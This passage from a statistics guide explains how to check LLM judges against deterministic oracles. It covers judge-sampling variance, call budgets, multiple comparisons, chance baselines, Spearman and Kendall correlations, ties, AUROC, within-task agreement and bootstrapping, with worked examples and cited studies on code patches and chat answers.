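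The effect of a prompt's wording also depends on the judge. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between them for another 5.6%. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave unusually low scores with a zero-shot prompt, which contains no worked examples, but its scores with the other prompts were within the range of the other judges. A prompt that is harmless with one judge can distort the scores of another, so a wording test needs repeating when the judge changes.

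Anyone running such a test should check that the model generates a new reply to each repeated call. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the models was at first returning stored replies, so 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies and the judges appeared perfectly consistent. Anand noticed because the repeated replies had the same identifiers as the originals.

### Spending a fixed budget of judge calls

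Averaging k independent judgments divides the variance from judge sampling by k, so the first few repeats help most. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four open models score solutions to research-level mathematics problems 64 times each. The average of eight scores differed from the average of all 64 by at most 5% of the scale on average. These solutions were harder to judge than most patches, so eight judgments are probably more than enough for a judge as steady as the one in the patch study.

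It is wasteful to repeat every judgment equally if only some of them vary. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose giving each new call to the output with the largest value of

variance of its scores / number of calls so far

Over time, each output gets judge calls in proportion to the variance of its scores. Suppose two patches have scores with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.05, and 26 calls are available. The rule gives the first patch one call and the second 25, so both average scores have a standard error of 0.01. With 13 calls each, the second patch's average would have a standard error of 0.014.

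Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the method starts with an equal number of calls for every output. Saha and colleagues tested it on 1,000 chat answers with two small judges and four criteria. With 50,000 calls, it beat an even split of 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and criterion and fell short in the other four, so their report that it needed about half as many calls for the same worst-case error is slightly generous. It also made about 20 calls on each answer before it began to adapt, which is more than most evaluations can make per answer in total.

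Repeated calls may not be worth making at all. Suppose two systems each produce one output per task on the same 100 tasks, and the per-task differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the mean difference is 0.30/√100, or 0.03, and the 95% interval is about ±0.059. A lead of 0.04 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

With the patch study's figure of 0.020, judge sampling contributes 2 × 0.020² = 0.0008 to the variance of each difference, less than 1% of the total of 0.30² = 0.09. Eliminating it with an unlimited number of calls would narrow the interval only from ±0.0588 to ±0.0585. The 0.0008 is somewhat too low because the noise is concentrated in a minority of patches, but removing even three times as much variance would only narrow the interval to ±0.058.

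Other changes narrow the interval more. Doubling the number of tasks brings it to about ±0.042. If half of the variance came from the outputs, running each system four times per task would bring it to about ±0.046. Using the same tasks for both systems also narrows the interval considerably, because a hard task lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels in the subtraction. If each system's scores had a standard deviation of 0.35 and the two systems had worked on separate sets of 100 tasks, the interval would be ±0.097.

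When each task has its own rubric, as in the patch study, the spread of the paired differences already includes noise from the rubrics. But if a single prompt applies to every task and its wording happens to favor one system, it does so on all 100 tasks, and neither the interval nor a larger set of tasks will reveal the problem.

The same applies to the choice of judge, as Anand's formula makes clear. With T tasks, J judges and R repeats of each judgment, the variance of the error in a system's score, relative to the other systems, is

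a/T + b/J + c/(TJ) + d/(TJR)

Here a measures how much the systems' relative strengths change from task to task, and it includes the variation in outputs if each system has only one output per task. The quantity b measures how much the judges differ in which systems they favor overall, c is their remaining disagreement about individual outputs, and d is the variation from judge sampling. More repeats reduce only the last term, and more tasks reduce every term except b/J.

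Adding tasks therefore cannot raise reliability with a single judge above a certain ceiling. On MT-Bench, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.600 for a pool of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and at 0.798 for the six current ones. The usual target is 0.8. These values won't carry over directly, because nine judges are a small sample and the questions did not involve checking patches. The ceiling was much higher, at 0.986, when judges chose the better of two answers in a comparison of 11 systems, but they then tended to favor the answer they saw first.

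### Ten systems that are equally good

Even a known standard error is easy to apply to the wrong comparison, such as the gap between the highest and lowest of many scores. Suppose ten systems are equally good and their mean scores have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard error of 0.02. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is then 3.08 standard errors, or about 0.062.

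For two systems chosen in advance, a difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × 0.02, or 0.055. The gap between first and last will exceed that more often than not, even though the systems do not truly differ. The winner's score is also likely to be above its true score, by 1.54 standard errors (about 0.03) on average, so a new run will tend to give a lower one.

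This is the problem of multiple comparisons. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level produces an average of 2.25 false alarms if all the systems are equal. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each pair must meet a level of about 0.11%, which in this example requires a difference of 0.092. This strict threshold will miss some real differences. When only one comparison matters, such as whether a new agent is better than the current one, it is better to choose that pair before seeing the scores and test only that pair. Another option is to use the first run to pick two or three finalists and compare them again on new tasks.

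One can also measure false alarms directly by entering the same system more than once. For twelve systems, Anand generated two more sets of answers with identical settings, so any difference between the copies had to be noise. If two copies of one agent score 0.05 apart, a lead of 0.05 over another agent is no reason to switch.

Published improvements are often too small to detect reliably. Anand estimated the smallest difference that each benchmark could reliably detect with one judge and its usual number of questions. It ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 improvements from published papers was 0.28 points. In an audit of 628 papers, fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

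### What chance alone would produce

An agreement figure also needs a baseline, because chance agreement is often not zero and may not be 50% either. A permutation test estimates this baseline by shuffling the judge's scores across outputs, recalculating the agreement, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The average across shuffles estimates chance agreement, and the share of shuffles that do at least as well as the real scores estimates how often chance alone would produce agreement that high.

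The shuffle must remove only the skill being tested. In the invented example with three systems and two tasks, the judge ordered six of nine pooled pairs correctly. Shuffling all six scores freely gives an average of 4.5 correct pairs, which makes six look like modest skill. Shuffling scores only among outputs for the same task gives a higher average. Four of the nine pairs compare a pass on the easy task with a failure on the hard one, and these always come out right because every score on the easy task is higher. One pair compares a pass on the hard task with a failure on the easy one, and it always comes out wrong. The other four pairs are within a task and come out right half the time. The average is therefore 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, so the judge did no better than chance under this shuffle.

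A wrong baseline can also hide a real effect, as happened in Asjad's study of decompiled code. This part of the study used an automatic measure, rather than an LLM judge, to score how close in meaning the names in Claude's refined code were to those in the original source. On 20 functions written for the study, which no model could have memorized, the refined code scored 0.309.

The right baseline for chance compares Claude's names with the original names from a different program. It averaged 0.237 over 1,000 resamples, and the refined code scored 0.072 above it. Acceptable synonyms for the original names scored only 0.435, so the refined code was more than a third of the way from chance to a good result. Asjad had first compared original names from one program with original names from another, which gave 0.311 and made it seem that Claude had recovered nothing. That baseline was 0.074 too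 high because programmers' names tend to be short and conventional, so they resemble one another even across unrelated programs, while Claude's names, such as "running_sum", resemble them less.

Asjad had already released a draft with the wrong conclusion. Outside readers of a late draft found the mistake, which, like the faulty test script, more data would not have exposed. The equivalent precaution for an LLM judge is to build the baseline from the judge's own scores, including their ties and their tendency to cluster near the top of the scale.

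### Effects that vanish with more data

The same naming measure showed an effect on a small set of functions that disappeared when more were included. The decompiler's made-up names hint at types, such as "iVar" for a whole number. Asjad swapped the names so that the hints no longer matched the types, and checked whether Claude's names got worse. On 12 textbook functions they did, by 0.054, with p = 0.021. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect.) On all 25 functions the difference was −0.005, with p = 0.65.

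This was one of six such comparisons. If there is no real effect in any of six independent tests, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. The p-value of 0.021 is above the Bonferroni threshold for six tests, 0.0083, so the correction would have given good reason to doubt the result before the other 13 functions were available. The p-value for a second effect, on the newly written functions, rose from 0.034 with 12 functions to 0.123 with 20.

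Very small samples have the opposite problem. Asjad's original plan was to test five functions with a signed-rank test, which uses the direction and relative size of each paired difference. With five pairs, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/2⁵, or 0.0625, so no effect, however large, could have met the planned threshold of 0.05. Meeting it requires at least six pairs. Someone comparing two systems on a handful of tasks should check the smallest possible p-value before running anything.

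Asjad had to repeat part of the study after losing some files. Claude refined the same code again from identical inputs, at a cost of $1.19. The verdict on every planned hypothesis stayed the same, but with 12 functions the smallest effect the study could reliably detect rose 44%, from 0.039 to 0.056, even though only the model's outputs had changed. The full set of 20 functions later gave a better figure of 0.047, but that came from a single run, so Asjad claims only 0.056.

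## Computing the agreement between two rankings

The choice of formula depends mainly on what the oracle returns. A graded oracle, such as a pass rate or a running time, ranks outputs or systems, and a rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking matches it. A pass/fail oracle only sorts outputs into two groups, so the useful measure is how often the judge scores a passing output above a failing one.

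### Rank correlations for graded oracles

Spearman's correlation compares each item's position in the two rankings. If n items have no ties, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau compares pairs of items instead. A pair is concordant if judge and oracle put the same item first, and discordant if they put different items first. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

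τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both measures are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and unrelated orders give 0 on average.

Suppose six systems have these pass rates and mean judge scores:

| System | Pass rate | Rank by tests | Mean judge score | Rank by judge | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 1 | 7.8 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.58 | 2 | 8.1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.50 | 3 | 7.4 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 0.41 | 4 | 7.5 | 3 | 1 |
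| E | 0.33 | 5 | 6.6 | 5 | 0 |
| F | 0.20 | 6 | 6.1 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.886. The judge reverses two of the 15 pairs (A with B, and C with D), so Kendall's tau is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.733. The two values are on different scales. Tau is easier to interpret because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs in the right order, here 13/15, or 87%.

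Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one large mistake lowers it more than it lowers Kendall's tau. If a judge moved F from last place to first and kept the other five in order, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.143 and Kendall's tau to 0.333.

Six systems can be ranked in only 720 orders, so a permutation test can count every order instead of shuffling at random. One order matches the tests perfectly, five differ from it by one swap of neighbors, and six differ by two separate swaps of neighbors, as the judge's order does. Only these 12 orders have a Spearman correlation of 0.886 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 12/720, or about 0.017. With Kendall's tau it is 20/720, or about 0.028, because eight more orders have the same tau as the judge's. The difference is small here, but it is a reason to choose the measure before seeing the results.

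Despite the high correlation and low p-value, the judge ranks the wrong system first. Another judge could rank the systems A, C, B, E, D, F, which puts the right system first, and get the same two coefficients. Anyone choosing a single system should therefore also report the pass rate lost by following the judge, which is 0.62 − 0.58, or 4 percentage points.

In practice, LLM judges often misrank close competitors. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three LLM judges read patches from 35 coding agents for 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking of the agents and the tests' ranking was between 0.71 and 0.79, so roughly 86% to 90% of the pairs of agents were in the right order. Li also chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In 11 of the resulting 60 comparisons across the three judges, the judge favored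 the version that did worse on the tests. Half of the true differences were below five percentage points, and in simulations a judge equally error-prone with every agent reversed slightly more than 11 comparisons. The reversals are therefore not evidence of favoritism, but they would still have misled a developer deciding whether to upgrade.

A third measure, Pearson's correlation, uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks. For the six systems, it is 0.945. It suits a graded oracle when the size of a difference matters as well as its direction, but a single extreme value can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an invented example in which adding one point far from the rest raises Pearson's correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's measure is 0.82.

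### Handling ties

LLM judges often give several outputs the same score. In Deutsch and colleagues' comparison of automatic measures of translation quality, a judge built on GPT-4 gave both translations the same score in 69.6% of pairs of English–German translations, compared with 0.7% for a model trained to predict decimal scores.

For Spearman's correlation, tied items share the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill, so two outputs tied for second place both get rank 2.5. The short formula above is not exact when there are ties, so Pearson's correlation is calculated on the ranks instead. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, calculating it separately for the outputs that answer each query and then averaging over queries.

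The usual version of Kendall's measure for tied data is tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T_J)(C + D + T_O))

where T_J counts the pairs that only the judge ties and T_O the pairs that only the oracle ties. Pairs that both tie don't appear in the formula, so a judge gets no direct credit for recognizing that two outputs are equally good.

Deutsch and colleagues show the consequence with six items whose true scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One judge scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is to reverse the last two. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, giving different scores to the four tied items. Tau-b is nearly the same for both judges, at 0.78 and 0.77, although the first gets 14 of the 15 pairs right when correct ties are counted and the second gets only 9.

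They therefore recommend pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the judge correctly orders or correctly ties. It comes to 0.93 and 0.60 in the example. A judge that gives decimal scores would rarely produce ties, so they also search for a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. It is best to set that threshold on one group of tasks and calculate the accuracy on another.

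Pairwise accuracy makes sense only if a tie in the oracle means equal quality. Two sorting functions with the same measured running time are equally fast. But two patches that pass the same tests may differ greatly in ways the tests don't cover, so it would be odd to penalize a judge for preferring one.

Ties can also remove tasks from an average without anyone noticing. If the judge gives every output for a task the same score, Spearman's correlation and tau-b both divide by zero, and researchers commonly leave such tasks out. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded the decimal scores of one translation measure into a few wide bands, its average tau-b rose greatly because many of the difficult comparisons had become ties and dropped out of the calculation. Someone comparing two judges should therefore check that both averages cover the same tasks.

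The comparison also needs a rule for missing scores. Chen and colleagues counted it as a wrong answer when a judge refused to score a text or could not fit it into its input. This makes sense for measuring how well a judge would work in practice. Leaving out the failures, as Gerek and colleagues did with eight overlong patches, measures only the quality of the scores that exist. The choice hardly matters with so few failures, but it would if a judge often failed on difficult outputs.

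### AUROC for pass/fail oracles

Suppose a task has P passing and F failing outputs, which makes P × F pairs of one passing and one failing output. If the judge scores the passing output higher in W of these pairs and ties T of them, then

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (P × F)

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) can be computed without plotting the curve. A value of 1 means that every passing output scores above every failing one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average.

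Take a task with two passing outputs, scored 0.9 and 0.6, and two failing outputs, scored 0.7 and 0.6:

| Passing output | Failing output | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The total is 2.5 out of 4, so the AUROC is 0.625. How the judge ranks the two passing outputs against each other doesn't affect the result, because the oracle doesn't rank one above the other.

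Tau-b is awkward here because its denominator includes pairs that the oracle ties but the judge does not. If a judge scores every passing output above every failing one and gives no two outputs the same score, its AUROC is 1. With seven passing and eight failing outputs, its tau-b is only √(56/105), or 0.73, because 56 of the 105 pairs have one output of each kind. With one passing and 14 failing outputs, the same perfect separation gives 0.37. An average of tau-b over tasks would depend partly on how many outputs happened to pass. AUROC is also still defined, at 0.5, when the judge gives every output the same score, so those tasks stay in the average.

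AUROC is undefined for a task where all outputs pass or all fail. The remaining tasks can be combined by averaging their AUROC values with equal weight or by pooling their pairs. Suppose a second task has one passing and one failing output, and the judge scores the failing one higher. The equal-weight average over both tasks is (0.625 + 0)/2, or 0.31, while pooling gives 2.5/5, or 0.50. Equal weights suit a person who will choose one output for each task, because each task then involves one decision. However, they give a task with a single pair as much influence as a task with 56.

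### How task difficulty can create agreement

A judge that reads only the task might give 0.9 to all ten outputs for an easy task and 0.4 to all ten for a hard one. In this example, eight outputs pass on the easy task and two on the hard one.

Pooling all twenty outputs gives 10 × 10 pairs of a passing and a failing output. The passing output has the higher score in 64 pairs and the lower score in 4, and the other 32 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the pooled AUROC is (64 + 16)/100, or 0.80, which would suggest a fairly good judge. On each task separately the AUROC is 0.5, because the judge gives every output for the same task the same score.

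To see where the pooled figure comes from, one can split every score into two parts:

score = task mean + deviation from the task mean

and do the same with the oracle's results, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. Within each task the deviations add up to zero, so the pooled covariance is simply the covariance of the task means plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations gives Pearson's correlation:

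r_pooled = √(b_J × b_O) × r_between + √(w_J × w_O) × r_within

Here b_J and w_J are the shares of the variance in the judge's scores that lie between tasks and within tasks, and b_O and w_O are the same shares for the oracle. The judge's and oracle's task means have correlation r_between, and their deviations from those means have correlation r_within.

For the judge that reads only the task, b_J is 1 and w_J is 0, so the second term is zero. With pass rates of 0.8 and 0.2, 36% of the oracle's variance is between tasks, and r_between is 1. The pooled correlation is therefore √0.36, or 0.6, and comes entirely from task difficulty.

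Researchers have built such judges as controls. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) analyzed a translation contest that included a scoring model with access only to the source text, not to the translations it was scoring. Its pooled correlation with expert ratings for English–German was 0.262, which put it 13th of 26 measures. BLEU, a long-established measure that compares a translation with a reference version, reached only 0.149. When DiIanni and Deutsch compared only translations of the same passage, the model's correlation was 0.000 and BLEU's was 0.196, so the pooled figures had ranked the two in the wrong order.

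There are two common ways to compute the within-task correlation for a graded oracle. One is to compute a correlation for each task and average the results. This can mislead when tasks have few outputs. If all but one of a task's outputs are perfect and the last has a trivial flaw, that flaw counts as much as a severe failure would on another task. The other way is to take each output's deviation from its task mean, pool the deviations across tasks, and compute a single correlation. DiIanni and Deutsch instead pool the differences between pairs of outputs for the same task, which gives the same value when every task has the same number of outputs.

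They tested the pooled version by treating two further rounds of human ratings as if they were automatic measures. On the 2023 English–German data, it ranked those ratings first and second, while pairwise accuracy ranked them fifth and eighth. This favors the pooled version if human experts are better raters than the automatic measures. But the pooled version is more sensitive to a single extreme score, so it is worth checking the data for one.

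Task difficulty doesn't always raise pooled agreement. Li looked at how the rate at which judges accepted failed work varied with the number of other agents that had succeeded at the same task. On tasks for web-browsing agents, judges accepted 12.4% of failures when no other agent had succeeded and between 23% and 26% when at least one had. On SWE-bench Verified the pattern was reversed. The acceptance rate for failed patches was 38 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the judge, on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none of them had. A judge that accepts failures most often on hard tasks will show lower agreement in a pooled comparison than within tasks. Subtracting a standard amount for difficulty therefore can't correct a pooled figure, and the within-task figure has to be calculated separately.

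### Choosing the best of four answers

The gap between pooled and within-task agreement matters most when people use a judge's scores to choose an output. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the gap's effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100.

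The reference labels in this study were quality scores between 0 and 1 stored with the data, not the results of program checks. Landesberg describes them as proxies for true quality. The study is therefore evidence about how a pooled correlation can mislead, not about how well GPT-5 agrees with a compiler or a test suite.

The pooled correlation between judge and reference scores was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. In the formula above, the within-prompt term is therefore √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. The other 0.41 came from agreement about which prompts had good answers overall, which doesn't help to choose among four answers to the same prompt.

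Landesberg measured the practical value of the judge by its recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best choice − quality of a random choice)

averaging each quality over all prompts. A recovery of 0 means that the judge did no better than picking at random, and 1 means that it always found the best answer. In the example with six systems, a random choice has an expected pass rate of 0.44, so picking B instead of A gives a recovery of (0.58 − 0.44)/(0.62 − 0.44), or 78%. Recovery can also be negative. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice averages 0.74, so a judge that picks the second-best answer does worse than chance.

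On the 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Ties accounted for much of the low agreement. The judge could use any number from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. The reference scores tied in only 16% of pairs. When neither the judge nor the reference scores tied, they agreed 67.6% of the time. Counting each of the judge's ties as half right lowered agreement to 55.2%.

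Landesberg then showed the same judge two answers side by side and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, this worked much better than comparing separate scores:

| | Separate scores | Side-by-side comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement, ties counting half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery when choosing one of two | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The most informative pairs are the 3,662 where the judge gave both answers the same score but the reference preferred one. In the side-by-side comparison, the judge nearly always chose one answer and was 78.5% accurate on these pairs, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores did not show. The recovery figures in the table are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs match an ordinary answer with a deliberately unhelpful one, but both methods judged the same pairs.

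The advantage of pairwise judging didn't carry over to choosing one of four answers by comparing every pair. In a test on 100 prompts with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% with separate scores and 68.6% with comparisons. Both samples are small. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens in both tests. Switching to pairwise judging without trying it on the actual task and number of candidates would be a mistake.

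Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem either. Landesberg fitted curves that brought the judges' scores closer to the reference scores without changing their order. The pooled correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery barely changed, as expected, since the order within each prompt stayed the same.

The choice of candidates had a much larger effect. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the same judge's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. A test that includes empty patches or obvious nonsense can similarly overstate how well a judge will choose among several plausible attempts.

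One part of the study used labels that are closer to a deterministic oracle. They recorded whether each answer was correct, for 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each.

| | Chat answers | Mathematics answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled correlation | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Share of reference variance between prompts | 81% | 30% |
| Recovery | 21% | 30% |

The gap between the two correlations was smaller because correctness varied mostly among answers to the same problem. The pooled correlation would have made the mathematics results look worse, although the judge was slightly more useful on mathematics.

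### Within-task agreement on code patches

Gerek and colleagues controlled for task difficulty by calculating the AUROC for each task and averaging the results with equal weight. They used 5,834 patches from the 400 tasks with mixed outcomes.

The mean AUROC was 0.826, with a 95% interval of 0.805 to 0.847. For a typical task, a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests had about a five-in-six chance of scoring above a randomly chosen patch that failed, counting ties as half. This is much better than chance, and task difficulty cannot explain it, because every comparison was between patches for the same task.

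Agreement varied widely between tasks. The median was 0.901, and on 109 of the 400 tasks the rubric scores separated the two groups perfectly. Chance can explain only a minority of these. Each task had between 12 and 56 pairs, and random scores are most likely to separate the groups perfectly on a task with one passing patch and 12 failing ones, where the probability is 1 in 13. Even if all 400 tasks had been like that, random scores would have separated the groups perfectly on about 31 of them.

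The AUROC was at or below 0.5 on 35 tasks, or 9% of them. Some of these tasks may have poor rubrics or faulty tests, and others may have had few passing or few failing patches. If only one patch passed, the AUROC depends on that patch's score, and a single wrong verdict on an important criterion can push that score below those of most failing patches. Weighting the tasks by their number of pairs raised the average AUROC slightly, to 0.836, so tasks with few pairs had not inflated the main result.

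The 85 tasks used to tune the rubric-writing instructions did not inflate the result. The mean AUROC was 0.760 on those tasks and 0.838 on the others. The tuning tasks may have been harder to judge, so the difference doesn't mean that tuning did harm.

Gerek and colleagues also calculated the AUROC for each group of criteria separately. The criteria on changed files gave 0.773, those on the issue's request 0.766 and those on runtime behavior 0.760. The criteria on collateral damage gave only 0.583, which makes sense, because a patch that changes almost nothing can avoid causing damage without fixing the bug. The complete rubric had a higher AUROC than any single group, so the groups must have caught partly different mistakes.

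These figures describe choices among patches for one task, not the ranking of systems by their failing patches.

### Bootstrapping over tasks

The interval of 0.805 to 0.847 comes from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of tasks. It treats the tasks at hand as a stand-in for all the tasks that someone might have collected:

1. Draw 400 tasks at random from the 400 available, allowing repeats. Some tasks will come up two or three times, and others not at all.
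2. Calculate the mean AUROC of this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 means and take the range that contains the middle 95%.

Five tasks with AUROC values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.70. One draw might contain 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.72, and another might contain 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.54. Such wide variation between draws suggests that five tasks are too few.

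The interval in the patch study is narrow because the study used many tasks (400), not because the tasks gave similar results. Its half-width of 0.021 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.011. Multiplying by √400 gives a standard deviation of about 0.21 between tasks. Someone using the rubric on one new bug should expect variation on that scale, which is much wider than the interval.

Drawing whole tasks rather than individual patches is important because patches for the same task share a rubric, a test suite and often a mistake. Fifteen of them therefore carry less information than fifteen patches for different tasks. Drawing patches individually would treat them as independent and usually make the interval too narrow.

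The same method works for a ranking of systems. Each draw gives every system a new pass rate and a new mean judge score, and these give a new Spearman or Kendall coefficient. All the systems must get the same tasks in each draw, as they did in Li's analysis. Otherwise one system might get more easy tasks than another, which could not happen in the real evaluation.

A bootstrap over tasks includes only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It keeps the same patches for each task, although the systems would have written different ones if run again. Resampling the patches as well works poorly when few of them passed. If one patch out of 15 passed, about 36% of the draws would contain no passing patch, and their AUROC would be undefined. Drawing the passing and failing patches separately avoids this, but the single passing patch then appears in every draw, so the bootstrap leaves out the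 uncertainty in its score.

The interval also leaves out the variation from rerunning the judge and from writing new rubrics. It applies only to tasks like those in the sample. The patch study's tasks are all in Python, so resampling them can't show how the rubric scores would do on Java.

Judge bias is a more serious omission. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who bootstrap judge scores usually assume that the scores reflect true quality. If they don't, the interval can be too narrow or centred on the wrong value. The paper proves that, without correct labels to check against, enough data will still reveal the true ranking if the judge gives only two scores, makes the same kinds of mistakes with every system and is right more often than it is misleading. With three or more score levels, even unlimited data may not be enough to determine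 the ranking.

For example, suppose a failure scores 1, a partial solution 2 and a full solution 3. System X always produces partial solutions, so its true mean is 2.0. System Y produces full solutions 60% of the time and failures 40% of the time, so its true mean is 2.2. The judge scores failures and full solutions correctly but scores half of all partial solutions as full ones. It therefore gives Y a mean of 2.2 and X a mean of 2.5, ranking the worse system first. The judge applies the same rules to both systems, and adding more tasks would only narrow the interval around its wrong answer.

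With a graded oracle, this error is easy to find by checking the judge's average score at each true level. A pass/fail oracle would hide part of it, since it counts both partial solutions and complete failures as failing.

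## What a correlation shows and does not show

Suppose the judge's score for an output is

J = aQ + E

where Q is the quality that the oracle checks, a is how strongly the score responds to it, and E is everything else that affects the score. The covariance between the score and the oracle's result O is then

cov(J, O) = a × cov(Q, O) + cov(E, O)

If the judge's errors are independent of the oracle's results, the last term is zero. The scores can then rise with the oracle's results only by chance or because a is above zero. A positive correlation too large to be due to chance is therefore evidence that some of the variation in the scores reflects what the oracle checks.

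The assumption is safe for judge noise, because random variation in the judge's wording can't depend on test results the judge isn't shown. It is less safe for stable errors, such as giving long patches higher scores for their length. If long patches also pass more often, the correlation can be positive even when a is zero.

In the patch study, the within-task AUROC of 0.826 is much too high to be due to noise alone. Gerek and colleagues conclude that passing patches tend to score above failing ones for the same task. They do not claim to have shown that the distances between scores are meaningful, that the results hold outside Python, or that a high-scoring patch will run.

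### The size of a difference

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same under any change that preserves that order. Tripling every score or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change Pearson's correlation either. A judge can therefore correlate perfectly with an oracle while making every difference look three times as large as it is.

Something close to this happened when Asjad compared an LLM judge with a person. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the usefulness of raw and refined decompiled code from 1 to 5. A volunteer who didn't know the study's hypotheses rated 20 of the same pairs. Over the 40 ratings, Spearman's correlation between the two was 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the refined version. Their average ratings were these:

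| | Raw code | Refined code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| LLM judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The difference between the judge's ratings for raw and refined code was 2.8 times as large as the volunteer's, mainly because the judge rated the raw code much lower. The correlation does not show this. It may also overstate how well the judge distinguishes quality, because half of the ratings are for raw code and half for refined code. A judge that could only tell those two groups apart would still get much of the order right.

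The comparison doesn't show whether the judge or the volunteer was wrong. The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering and, on four pairs shown twice, gave the same rating only a quarter of the time. But the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the 20 pairs and across all four qualities, so random inconsistency probably doesn't explain the difference. Asjad recommends checking LLM judges on the size of effects as well as on ranking.

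The size of an improvement matters whenever achieving it requires extra resources. A gain of 3.45 points might justify an extra model call for every function when a gain of 1.25 would not. A pass/fail oracle can't establish how large the gain is because, as Gerek and colleagues point out, it doesn't measure closeness and so can't show whether 0.7 is nearer the truth than 0.6. That requires a graded oracle or human ratings, and a comparison of average scores as well as rankings. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applied a stricter test of this kind to 54 LLM judges. Thirty-six had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on Cohen's kappa, which falls if a judge is consistently too generous.

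### Whether the systems differ at all

Ten equally good systems will get different scores by luck, as in the earlier example. If each would solve half of all possible tasks, the luckiest will typically finish about 15 percentage points ahead of the unluckiest on a sample of 100. A flawless judge reading the same patches would give the luckiest system the highest average, because its patches are better on those 100 tasks. The judge's ranking would match the tests' ranking perfectly, even though no system is better than any other across all possible tasks.

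The remedy is to stop the judge and the oracle from sharing outputs:

1. Divide the tasks at random into two halves.
2. Rank the systems by their judge scores on one half and by their test results on the other.
3. Compute the rank correlation, then swap the halves and compute it again.
4. Repeat this for many random divisions and average the results.

If the systems are equally good, luck on one half of the data doesn't predict luck on the other, so the expected correlation is zero. With only ten systems, the correlation from a single evaluation can still be well above or below zero by chance. A thousand divisions of the same data aren't independent experiments, so the spread of their correlations isn't a confidence interval. The check also doesn't remove anything that affects a system on every task, such as a faulty installation.

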